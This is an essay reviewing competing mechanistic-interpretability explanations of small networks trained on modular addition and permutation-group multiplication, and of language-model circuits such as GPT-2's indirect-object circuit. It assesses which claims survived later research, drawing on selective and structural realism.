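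The networks with trained attention seem unlikely to be pure Clocks, but they may not be pure Pizzas either. On Zhong and colleagues' gradient measure, they are 0.78 from the networks with constant attention, more than half the distance between constant attention and side-by-side embeddings (1.35). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that, with trained attention, a few first-layer neurons carry a product term, and they describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity.

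The torus is more of a surprise. In a network with independent phases, a neuron's average contribution to the score of *c* works out at

(4/3π²) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This doesn't depend on *a* − *b*. Apart from the constant, it equals the Clock's score, and it is the same for (0, 29) as for (10, 20). *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built this way gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

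According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, nobody had previously identified the torus as a possible representation, although Andrey Gromov had described neurons of the right form in 2023. Someone who tested a network with side-by-side embeddings on inputs like (0, 29) that year would have found no weakness, rejected the Pizza and concluded that the network was a Clock. The test would have been sound, but the right explanation wasn't among the options. This is a small example of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, and it took about two years to discover.

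Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasise what the shapes have in common. Adding a torus's coordinates in pairs turns it into a disc, and they suggest that every network carries out the same map from a torus to a circle, with different intermediate steps. This is true at a high enough level but not very informative, because modular addition is already a map from two angles to one if *a* and *b* are angles. The disc and the torus also lead to different scores for (0, 29), so predicting a network's weak points still requires knowing which one it uses.

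### Support from outside the group

All five people behind the fourth explanation also worked on the fifth, so the agreement between the two explanations is weak evidence. The best independent support I found is *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), which trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters sometimes stood for the numbers. Attention could have multiplied, but the MLP's input was almost exactly a sum of one vector for each number. Given only that sum, the MLP got 99.94% of the pairs right. The inputs to its neurons closely matched a cosine in *a* plus a cosine in *b*. The same matrix produced both vectors, so the two cosines have equal phases, which implies a disc. This analysis covers only one training run.

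*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports Yip and colleagues. In networks trained on sums modulo 23, it reports neurons with a single frequency, a doubled outgoing phase, and phases spread evenly enough for the neurons' errors to cancel. These networks add the two embeddings by design, so they can't be used to decide between the disc and the torus.

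Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, call circular embeddings and output weights a robust regularity across studies of the task. They argue that spreading the answers over many dimensions would separate them slightly better, but training also penalises large weights, and a circle needs much smaller ones. Their theory concerns a network that settles on one circle, whereas most other studies found several frequencies. "Robust" is also a little strong, given that only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had cleanly circular embeddings. Perhaps the waves are more regular in the inputs to neurons, where McCracken and colleagues looked for them.

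None of these works disputes the disc, but the Clock remains in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats it as the established account of the original transformer and builds a "multilingual" version of the task on it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to modular multiplication, but credits the approximate Chinese remainder account with unifying all known algorithms for addition. Neither paper tests what the MLP receives in a network trained on addition.

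### The verdicts

The table applies the three verdicts to the main claims.

| Claim | First made by | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network turns numbers into angles, combines them, and picks the answer on which several frequencies agree | Nanda and colleagues | Causal structure | Kept |
| The MLP's output contains the cosine and sine of the sum's angle | Nanda and colleagues | Representation | Kept |
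| With trained attention, the MLP receives a point at the sum's angle | Zhong and colleagues | Representation | Dropped: it receives something close to a disc |
| Trained attention does the multiplying | Zhong and colleagues | Implementation | Dropped: the ReLU neurons do most of it |
| With constant attention, the MLP receives the average of two points | Zhong and colleagues | Representation | Kept |
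| Networks with trained attention follow a different algorithm from those with constant attention | Zhong and colleagues | Causal structure | Dropped |
| In a Pizza network, scores shrink when the inputs are nearly opposite | Zhong and colleagues | Causal structure | Kept as a special case: true of the main frequencies, not of the total |
| With constant attention, a neuron's outgoing phase is twice its incoming phase | Yip and colleagues | Implementation | Kept |
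| The input to a first-layer neuron is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* | McCracken and colleagues | Implementation | Kept, but mostly by the same authors |

Structural claims did no better than the others here. The most general structural claim survived, but later researchers dropped the equally structural claim that there were two algorithms. Two of the three implementation claims also survived. Nine claims are too few to compare survival rates, and someone else might have divided the explanations into claims differently.

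The surviving implementation claims describe what the neurons in a layer have in common, without naming any particular neuron. Nanda and colleagues also made claims about particular parts, for example that two of their network's four heads computed products while the other two enlarged the embeddings. The later papers did not re-examine that network, so these claims have been neither confirmed nor refuted. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether claims about individual heads or neurons last.

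Selective realism does fairly well. Nanda and colleagues' main successes were the effects of removing frequencies and the fit of the cosine formula to the scores. Both follow without the claim that attention does the multiplying, so they gave a selective realist in 2023 no reason to believe that claim. But the claim did correctly predict that the gradients would differ when attention is trained, which a pure disc with fixed, equal weights doesn't predict. The product terms that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in a few neurons may explain this difference. If so, attention does a small part of the multiplying.

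## Group multiplication: two rival explanations and the one that joined them

Addition modulo *n* is one example of a mathematical group, and researchers have trained small networks on many others. The best-studied is the group of rearrangements of five objects. Two teams reverse-engineered networks with the same architecture trained on this group and published incompatible algorithms. A third team then found that both had described the individual neurons correctly but neither had found the whole algorithm.

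### Shuffles, cosets and matrices

A permutation of five cards in a row is a shuffle that specifies where the card in each place goes. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them. Doing shuffle *y* and then shuffle *x* has the same effect as a single shuffle, the product *xy*. The order matters. If we swap places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3, the first card ends up in place 3, but if we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in place 2.

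A group is a set of things that combine in this way. One of them must change nothing, each must have one that undoes it, and (*xy*)*z* must equal *x*(*yz*). The 120 shuffles form the group S<sub>5</sub>. The network receives *x* and *y* and must output *xy*, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

The 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. The 24 shuffles that move that card to place 1 are a coset of this subgroup, as are the 24 that move it to place 2, and so on. Sorting the shuffles by which card they bring to place 1 gives the cosets of a different subgroup. A third subgroup consists of the 60 even shuffles, those we can build from an even number of swaps.

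A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining members: ρ(*xy*) = ρ(*x*)ρ(*y*). For example, if three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. Four objects fit the corners of a tetrahedron, and five fit five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which gives the "standard" representation of S<sub>5</sub> by 4 × 4 matrices. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Both are irreducible representations, or irreps, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. S<sub>5</sub> has seven irreps. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irrep.

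### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve the task as follows:

1. Turn *x* and *y* into the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*xy*).
3. Give each candidate answer *z* a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*<sup>−1</sup>), where *z*<sup>−1</sup> undoes *z*.

If *z* is right, the last matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and the best wrong answers, which misplace two cards, score 2.

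Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128 neurons in its single hidden layer. The weights of 119 neurons came from the standard representation and those of 7 from the sign representation, while the other 2 neurons never fired. Traces from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The researchers could also read ρ(*xy*) off the hidden layer almost perfectly. When they removed the part of the activations that encoded ρ(*xy*) for the standard representation, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They found the same general pattern in networks trained on seven different groups.

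However, only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons' outputs came from ρ(*xy*). Most of it depended on *x* alone (39.6%) or *y* alone (37.1%). The researchers also worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply 1 × 1 matrices, but not how they could multiply larger ones. Nanda and colleagues' first account of modular addition had the same gap.

### Ruling out cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S<sub>5</sub> and another 100 on permutations of six objects. Each neuron adds a number that depends on *x* to a number that depends on *y*, then applies the ReLU. The researchers noticed that these numbers took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They measured this by dividing the variance within cosets by the total variance, and the ratio was below one in a million for the vast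 majority of neurons.

In one of their examples, *x* brings the card in place *j* to place 1, and *y* sends the card in place 5 to place *k*. The neuron's two numbers are:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from *x*, if *j* is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from *y*, if *k* is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(*k* − *j*), which is zero only if *j* = *k*. In that case *y* puts the card where *x* will pick it up, so *xy* moves it from place 5 to place 1. If the neuron fires, *xy* doesn't make that move, and the neuron lowers the scores of the 24 candidates that do.

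The neuron also does not fire when *k* is less than *j*, because the sum is then negative. Stander and colleagues thought that other neurons must compensate, such as one with the opposite signs, so that together they act almost like an on/off switch for the coset. Twenty-five such switches, one for each pair of starting place and destination, are enough to identify any shuffle.

They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. In their view, the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that *xy* and *z* share. For the standard representation, that count is the trace plus one, so the scores could not distinguish between the two explanations.

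### One circuit behind both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a pattern in the weights that both teams had missed. It involves what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of ρ only rearrange among themselves. The five evenly spaced points in four dimensions are a ρ-set for the standard representation. The score that the circuit gives to *z* is

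−Σ<sub>b,b′</sub> (*b* · ρ(*z*)*b*′) × ReLU[ *b* · ρ(*x*)*a* − *a* · ρ(*y*)*b*′ ].

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors *b* and *b*′ in the ρ-set, with one neuron (or a few that act as one) for each pair. The vector *a* is the same for every neuron in the circuit.

In terms of cards, *b*′ is a starting place, *b* is a destination, and *a* assigns a number to each place. If those numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for starting place 5 and destination 1 is the one in Stander and colleagues' example.

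For a given candidate *z*, the 25 terms add up to a constant minus a penalty for each card. The penalty is ReLU(*p* − *q*), where *q* is the number of the place where *y* puts the card, and *p* is the number of the place from which *x* would move it to where *z* puts it. If *z* is right, *p* = *q* for every card, so there is no penalty. If *z* is wrong, *p* and *q* differ for some cards. The differences *p* − *q* add up to zero over the five cards, so at least one must be positive, which lowers *z*'s score.

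This is why the circuit doesn't need a partner with opposite signs for each neuron. It also explains why networks do even better with absolute values in place of ReLUs, a result that Stander and colleagues considered evidence against matrix multiplication. ReLU(*u*) is half of *u* plus half of |*u*|. The *u* parts cancel over the whole circuit, so switching to |*u*| roughly doubles the neurons' useful output.

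The circuit doesn't compute traces. With the numbers above, the right answer scores 8, and wrong answers that misplace two cards score 6, 4, 2 or 0 depending on which two, whereas the trace would be 2 for each of these wrong answers. But the circuit does reproduce Chughtai and colleagues' measurements of single neurons. In the neuron from the example, 39% of the variance in the output depends on *x* alone, 39% on *y* alone, and 12% on *xy* alone, compared with the 39.6%, 37.1% and 11.3% that they measured. So ρ(*xy*) can appear in the hidden layer without a separate matrix multiplication step.

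Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the ρ-set form exactly when they come from a single irrep and are constant on cosets. Neither property is enough by itself. The trace of the standard representation of S<sub>5</sub> comes from a single irrep, but it isn't constant on cosets because only the identity reaches its highest value. A function that equals 1 for shuffles that move card 5 to place 1, and 0 for all others, is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard representation with the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. For a single set of weights, then, the new observation is the two old ones combined. The new information is that different neurons share the vector *a* and together cover every pair in the ρ-set.

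These relations help explain why, in 2023, Chughtai and colleagues found the standard representation much more often than another irrep that also has 4 × 4 matrices in 50 networks trained on S<sub>5</sub>. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The other irrep needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons. The only six-dimensional irrep, which none of the 50 networks learned, would need 400 neurons. Wu and colleagues don't mention these frequencies among the steps that led them to the circuit, so the frequencies seem to be a novel prediction in Psillos's sense.

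### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a compact proof, a method from earlier work by Jason Gross and colleagues. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input. A program takes the weights and the explanation, and then:

1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly;
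2. finds the idealised network's margin, meaning the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong score;
3. calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones;
4. counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

The real network must be right on all the inputs counted, so a bad explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The ρ-set explanation saves work in step 2 because the idealised network has the same margin for all 14,400 inputs, so the program needs to run it only once.

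Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S<sub>5</sub>. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The program based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. For most networks the guarantee was close to either 100% or 0%. They inspected the weights and found that 55% of the networks fitted the ρ-set explanation, and the average guarantee for those was 91.7%. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

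The running times don't include the search for each network's irreps and ρ-sets, which Wu and colleagues repeated several times, keeping the best result. The saving therefore measures how much the explanation simplifies the check, rather than a practical gain in speed. The 91.7% figure is also a little too favorable, since they looked for misfits after the guarantees had failed. But the defects they found are real features of the weights. In some networks *a* varies from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of vectors are missing.

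They warn against reading too much into the 0% for cosets. To write the program, they had to turn an informal explanation into exact bounds, and they may have been too pessimistic about whatever the explanation left open. A failed proof is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a good guarantee is strong evidence for one.

### Interventions that couldn't tell the difference

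Stander and colleagues relied on interventions to confirm their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so it has no useful cosets.

| Intervention | Result on S<sub>5</sub> | Result on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% accuracy | 99.55% accuracy |
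| Swap the weights for *x* and *y* | 1% accuracy | 3.85% accuracy |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% accuracy | 0% accuracy |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% accuracy | 99.69% accuracy |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | Loss falls from 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | Loss falls from 0.071 to 0.0045 |

The results go in the same direction every time. Under selective realism's deletion procedure, the predictions still follow without the claim about cosets, so their success was no reason to believe it. Stander and colleagues' explanation was about exact cosets, so this holds even if addition modulo 53 involves approximate ones, which McCracken and colleagues consider the counterpart of the cosets in permutation networks. Stander and colleagues had better evidence from the weights, and from removing the neurons that weren't concentrated on cosets, which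 left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S<sub>5</sub>.

### The networks left over

All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had both properties that the earlier teams had found in single neurons, yet the new circuit explained only about half of the networks. The explanation failed more often for other groups, including 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five.

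Networks in which *a* varies have higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that they got stuck in a poor solution. Networks with missing pairs might be approximating the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral. Neither idea has much evidence yet, and two later theoretical papers don't settle the matter.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Using an approximation that holds early in training, they proved that for any finite group each neuron almost certainly settles on one irrep (together with its mirror image, if it has a separate one). They also derived a relation between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had observed. This is good independent support for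 Chughtai and colleagues' claim about single neurons. It gives less support to the claim about cosets, since weights can satisfy the theorem without being constant on any coset. He and colleagues proved how the neurons combine only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, with some exceptions, so this proof doesn't cover S<sub>5</sub>.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, give some reason not to dismiss the trace formula. They also studied networks without ReLUs. If such a network is wide enough and each neuron is confined to its irrep, the lowest-error solution scores candidates by the trace, at least with the simplest input encoding. For the standard representation of S<sub>5</sub>, 768 neurons would be enough. So Chughtai and colleagues' formula might be exactly right for some networks, though not for the ones they were explaining.

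### What the third explanation kept

These verdicts apply to the networks that fit Wu and colleagues' circuit:

| Claim | First made by | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's weights come from a single irrep | Chughtai and colleagues | Implementation | Kept |
| The hidden layer contains ρ(*xy*) | Chughtai and colleagues | Representation | Kept |
| The network scores candidates by the trace of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*<sup>−1</sup>) | Chughtai and colleagues | Causal structure | Dropped, though it is a fair approximation |
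| Each neuron's input weights are constant on cosets | Stander and colleagues | Implementation | Kept |
| When a neuron fires, *xy* is outside a particular coset | Stander and colleagues | Representation | Kept |
| Extra neurons make up for what the ReLU hides, to form a switch for each coset | Stander and colleagues | Causal structure | Dropped |

This is nearly the opposite of what a structural realist would predict, because the two claims about causal structure failed and the claims about neurons held up. A looser description of the structure, such as that the network scores candidates higher when they agree with *xy*, would still be true, but it would be true of any network that solves the task.

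A structural realist might also reply that the surviving claims describe mathematical patterns, as Fresnel's formulas do, and don't mention any particular neuron. That is true, as it was of the implementation claims that lasted in modular addition. But these patterns are in the weights of individual neurons, and someone who counts them as structure can no longer say that structure is what remains when we ignore the parts.

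The level of a claim may matter less than how directly researchers can check it. Anyone with the weights can calculate whether a neuron uses one irrep or is constant on cosets, and all three teams got much the same answer. Nobody could identify the algorithm this directly, so the first two teams inferred it from properties of single neurons, which left open how the neurons worked together.

A selective realist could have doubted as early as 2023 that the network multiplies matrices. The damage from removing ρ(*xy*) shows that the output depends on it, but not how the network produces it. Counting shared cosets would explain the fit between scores and traces equally well. The deletion procedure would have marked the multiplication step as unsupported if someone had thought of counting cosets.

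## Circuits in language models: whether the same wiring is found twice

The networks in the last two sections did one job each, and researchers could work out what whole layers of neurons had in common. A language model does many jobs with the same parts, so researchers usually look for the circuit behind one behaviour. They tend to publish one circuit per task, as if there were only one to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate circuit.

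### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, for example as "either one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A full explanation would include which of these the network uses and which neurons are involved.

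Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit that does the task by itself and then interpret its neurons. Others start with an algorithm and look for internal states that match its variables, using interchange interventions as the test. Each strategy has to settle a "what" and a "where", so there are four ways for an explanation to fail to be unique. All four occurred in the XOR network:

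| Question | Answers that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Which circuit does the task? | 85 circuits |
| What do the circuit's neurons compute? | About 536 interpretations per circuit |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms they tried |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 locations, for the two algorithms together |

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "true", but AND if we count only values above 0.75. Our interpretation of later neurons has to fit the cut-off we choose, which excludes some combinations but leaves many.

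The problem got worse in larger networks. As hidden-layer width increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer unused components.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Adding an irrelevant neuron to a perfect circuit can produce a second perfect circuit, and the team counted both. XOR is also an easy test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. But the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. None of these results relied on the very flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues proved can fit almost any algorithm.

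Méloux and colleagues don't think that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different circuit for having one extra neuron. They suggest that a pragmatist needn't mind, as long as the explanations are useful. Someone who wants to know how the network works has more reason to worry.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence, as in the earlier example where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer, "Juana", is the indirect object and the only name that isn't repeated. In their account, some heads detect that "Kristi" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass this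 information to the end of the sentence, where name-mover heads copy the other name. Gao used this circuit of more than two dozen heads as a measure of progress.

The account has needed several amendments, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews many of them. Wang and colleagues themselves found backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the main name movers. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit fails on some types of input, including some quite ordinary ones. The same year, Nainani and colleagues tried variants of the prompt for which the proposed algorithm shouldn't work. For example, it should fail when a prompt repeats both names, because repetition no longer singles out the wrong one. The model used all the same heads, with some extra connections.

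In that case the list of heads changed less than the algorithm did. Tigges and colleagues found the reverse when they followed Pythia models through training and across sizes. Individual heads changed roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The results are compatible because the first compares prompts within a single trained model, while the second compares different models, or the same model at different points in training.

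Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families according to the wording, such as which name comes first. They also found that a name-mover head can carry quite different signals for different wordings while still moving a name. So we may correctly describe what a head does without knowing how it does it.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

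*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a more controlled test, in which the task stays the same and only the words change. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The words are all fairly rare in some prompts and all common in others.

The team used a search method called ACDC, which starts with every connection between a model's components and tests them one at a time. It replaces a connection's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated ones, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. The team ran each search three times, with new words each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. This gave 75 circuits.

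In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average (the connections in both, as a share of the connections in either). But two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency. Someone who had run only one search per band might have concluded from the differences that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism.

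The team then tested whether connections found in only one band's circuit helped only with that band. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those specific to one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words the added connections came from and by 73 points on other words. In the smallest model, the gain on other words was 81% as large as the gain on the original words.

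The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those found in all five did much worse, with only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Someone who believed only in these shared connections would therefore be left with something that can't do the task. A likely reason is that the model has several routes for the same information, and each circuit includes enough of them, but not always the same ones.

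Interchange interventions gave more direct evidence of a single mechanism. When the team replaced the activations at the last position with those from another prompt, the four larger models switched to that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

To check that the methods could detect two mechanisms when there were two, the team trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. The first symbol of a prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling attention heads in the last three layers damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs did the opposite. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. This time, parts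 specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The control shows that the methods can detect a large, deliberate difference, though they might still miss a subtler one in an ordinary language model.

The team also repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, with prompts like "The letters in the drawer". The circuits again differed but worked about equally well across frequency bands. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every position in the prompt at once, so these circuits wouldn't reveal whether the model used the same connections at different positions for rare and common words. The team did not test circuits made of features instead of heads and MLPs.

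### Circuits that fail on different examples

Two months later, *Explanation Multiplicity* reported that circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable. This is the study whose analyses disagreed about whether the behaviour belongs to the early or the late layers. It varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to replace the removed signals with, and how to decide when a circuit is good enough. Fewer than half of the 15,840 planned combinations produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

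The study then compared which examples the circuits got right. Two circuits agreed on this 60% of the time, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we would expect if the circuits' errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.015. If the circuits were all versions of one mechanism, the study argues, they should succeed and fail on the same examples.

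### Why the two studies disagree

The models and tasks differ, so either could be responsible. This seems unlikely to be the whole answer, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found broadly similar results across five models and two tasks. A planned replication of *Explanation Multiplicity* on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would help to settle this, but it had not been run by August 2026.

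A bigger difference is how well the circuits work. The circuits from the four larger Pythia models all kept at least 80% of their model's accuracy. In GPT-2 small, a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. There is no reason to expect circuits that can't do the task to have the same wiring.

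The search method probably contributed to this. The GPT-2 study estimated each connection's importance from gradients, which is much faster than testing connections one by one. When the Pythia team tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit sizes, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%.

However, poor circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even when accuracy reached 95%. The rest of the disagreement seems to come from the tests.

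The Pythia team also checked whether their circuits were right about the same examples, and reported agreement of 78% to 93% for the four larger models, without correcting for chance. Their circuits had average accuracies between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92% of examples. At 88% accuracy, they will agree on 79%. These figures almost exactly match the range the team reported, so a kappa for the Pythia circuits might have been close to zero as well. The two studies may have found much the same thing and described it differently.

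A low kappa is also doubtful evidence of different mechanisms. All the circuits in the GPT-2 study came from one trained model, which uses all of its connections on every input. A circuit makes mistakes that the full model doesn't because the researcher has removed some of those connections. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism and still fail on different examples because they are missing different supporting connections. So a low kappa is a good reason not to use one circuit to predict another's errors, but it doesn't show that the model does the task in two ways.

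Equal accuracy doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism either, because two different mechanisms could be equally accurate. The Pythia team's interchange interventions are better evidence, but the GPT-2 study has no equivalent.

The conflict about early and late layers may also come partly from how the circuits were labelled. The GPT-2 study labelled each circuit by the layers that dominated it. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues described runs from early heads to late ones, so either label could fit, depending on which connections the search kept. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still had conflicting labels, compared with 38% for random sets of connections. The circuits therefore carry some information about location, but not enough to rely on a single circuit.

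### Counting the heads that carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked a narrower question about the indirect-object task, one they could answer exactly. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so the right answers differ too. In each interchange intervention, they ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads, at the last word only, with the same heads' outputs on the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the second prompt's answer a higher probability than the first's. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set for which the swap succeeds more than, say, 90% of the time.

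In GPT-2 small, a second team tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads individually and in every possible pair. The smallest successful set had three heads, all from the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues named in 2022. Of the 14 most influential heads, 11 were in the 2022 circuit, compared with the two or three expected by chance. This is good evidence for the original list, although the two teams used similar prompts and related kinds of intervention.

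The three heads carry the information that decides between the names, but other parts of the model still have to produce and use that information, so this doesn't mean that a circuit of more than two dozen heads has shrunk to three.

He and colleagues then examined five models with the GPT-2 small architecture. The models were trained the same way and differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Each needed two heads to pass the 90% threshold. At 95%, three models needed two heads and two needed three. The head numbers, which are arbitrary, differed from model to model, but every pair had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. So there may be a recurring pattern in where the heads are, even if no particular head recurs.

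The size of a circuit is quite fragile, because a small change near the threshold can look like a change of mechanism. In one of the five models, the circuit went from two heads to three and back again during the second half of training (at the 95% threshold), while accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The success rate of the best pair of heads fell only from 95.8% to about 94% before recovering to 96.3%.

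Some of the differences are harder to dismiss. The team trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At the 90% threshold, ten needed two of their six hidden neurons to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to recall a country's capital, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each needed three.

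### Why one claim is cheap and the other costly

Showing that some set of at most three heads is enough requires a very different amount of evidence from showing that no smaller set is enough.

To establish the first claim, a researcher needs only one set that works. Suppose that its true success rate is μ, the threshold is τ, and the acceptable risk of a false claim is α. Even if the researcher already knows which set to test, the average number of interventions can't be lower than

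ln(1/α) / D, where D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

D measures how much each intervention helps to distinguish the true success rate from the threshold. With a 90% threshold and a 5% risk, the minimum is 293 interventions if the true rate is 94%, about 5,200 if it is 91%, and about 21,000 if it is 90.5%. When the gap between the true rate and the threshold is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. The formula doesn't include the number of heads in the set.

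To establish the second claim, the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Most of them fail immediately, and two failures in a row are enough to exclude a set, because one that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. But there are many sets to test. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 336 heads. On a multiple-choice task, the team needed 160 interventions to establish that some set of three heads is enough, 672 to rule out each head on its own, and 112,560 to rule out all 56,280 pairs. Ruling out every set of three in the same model would take more than 12 million.

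The team applied this method to seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim that some set of at most *k* heads is enough, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions. This is close to the kind of advance record that would help a selective realist. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range. The three failures all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets had success rates of about 98.1%. The exact circuit size was much harder to establish, and at the 90% threshold they did so for only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

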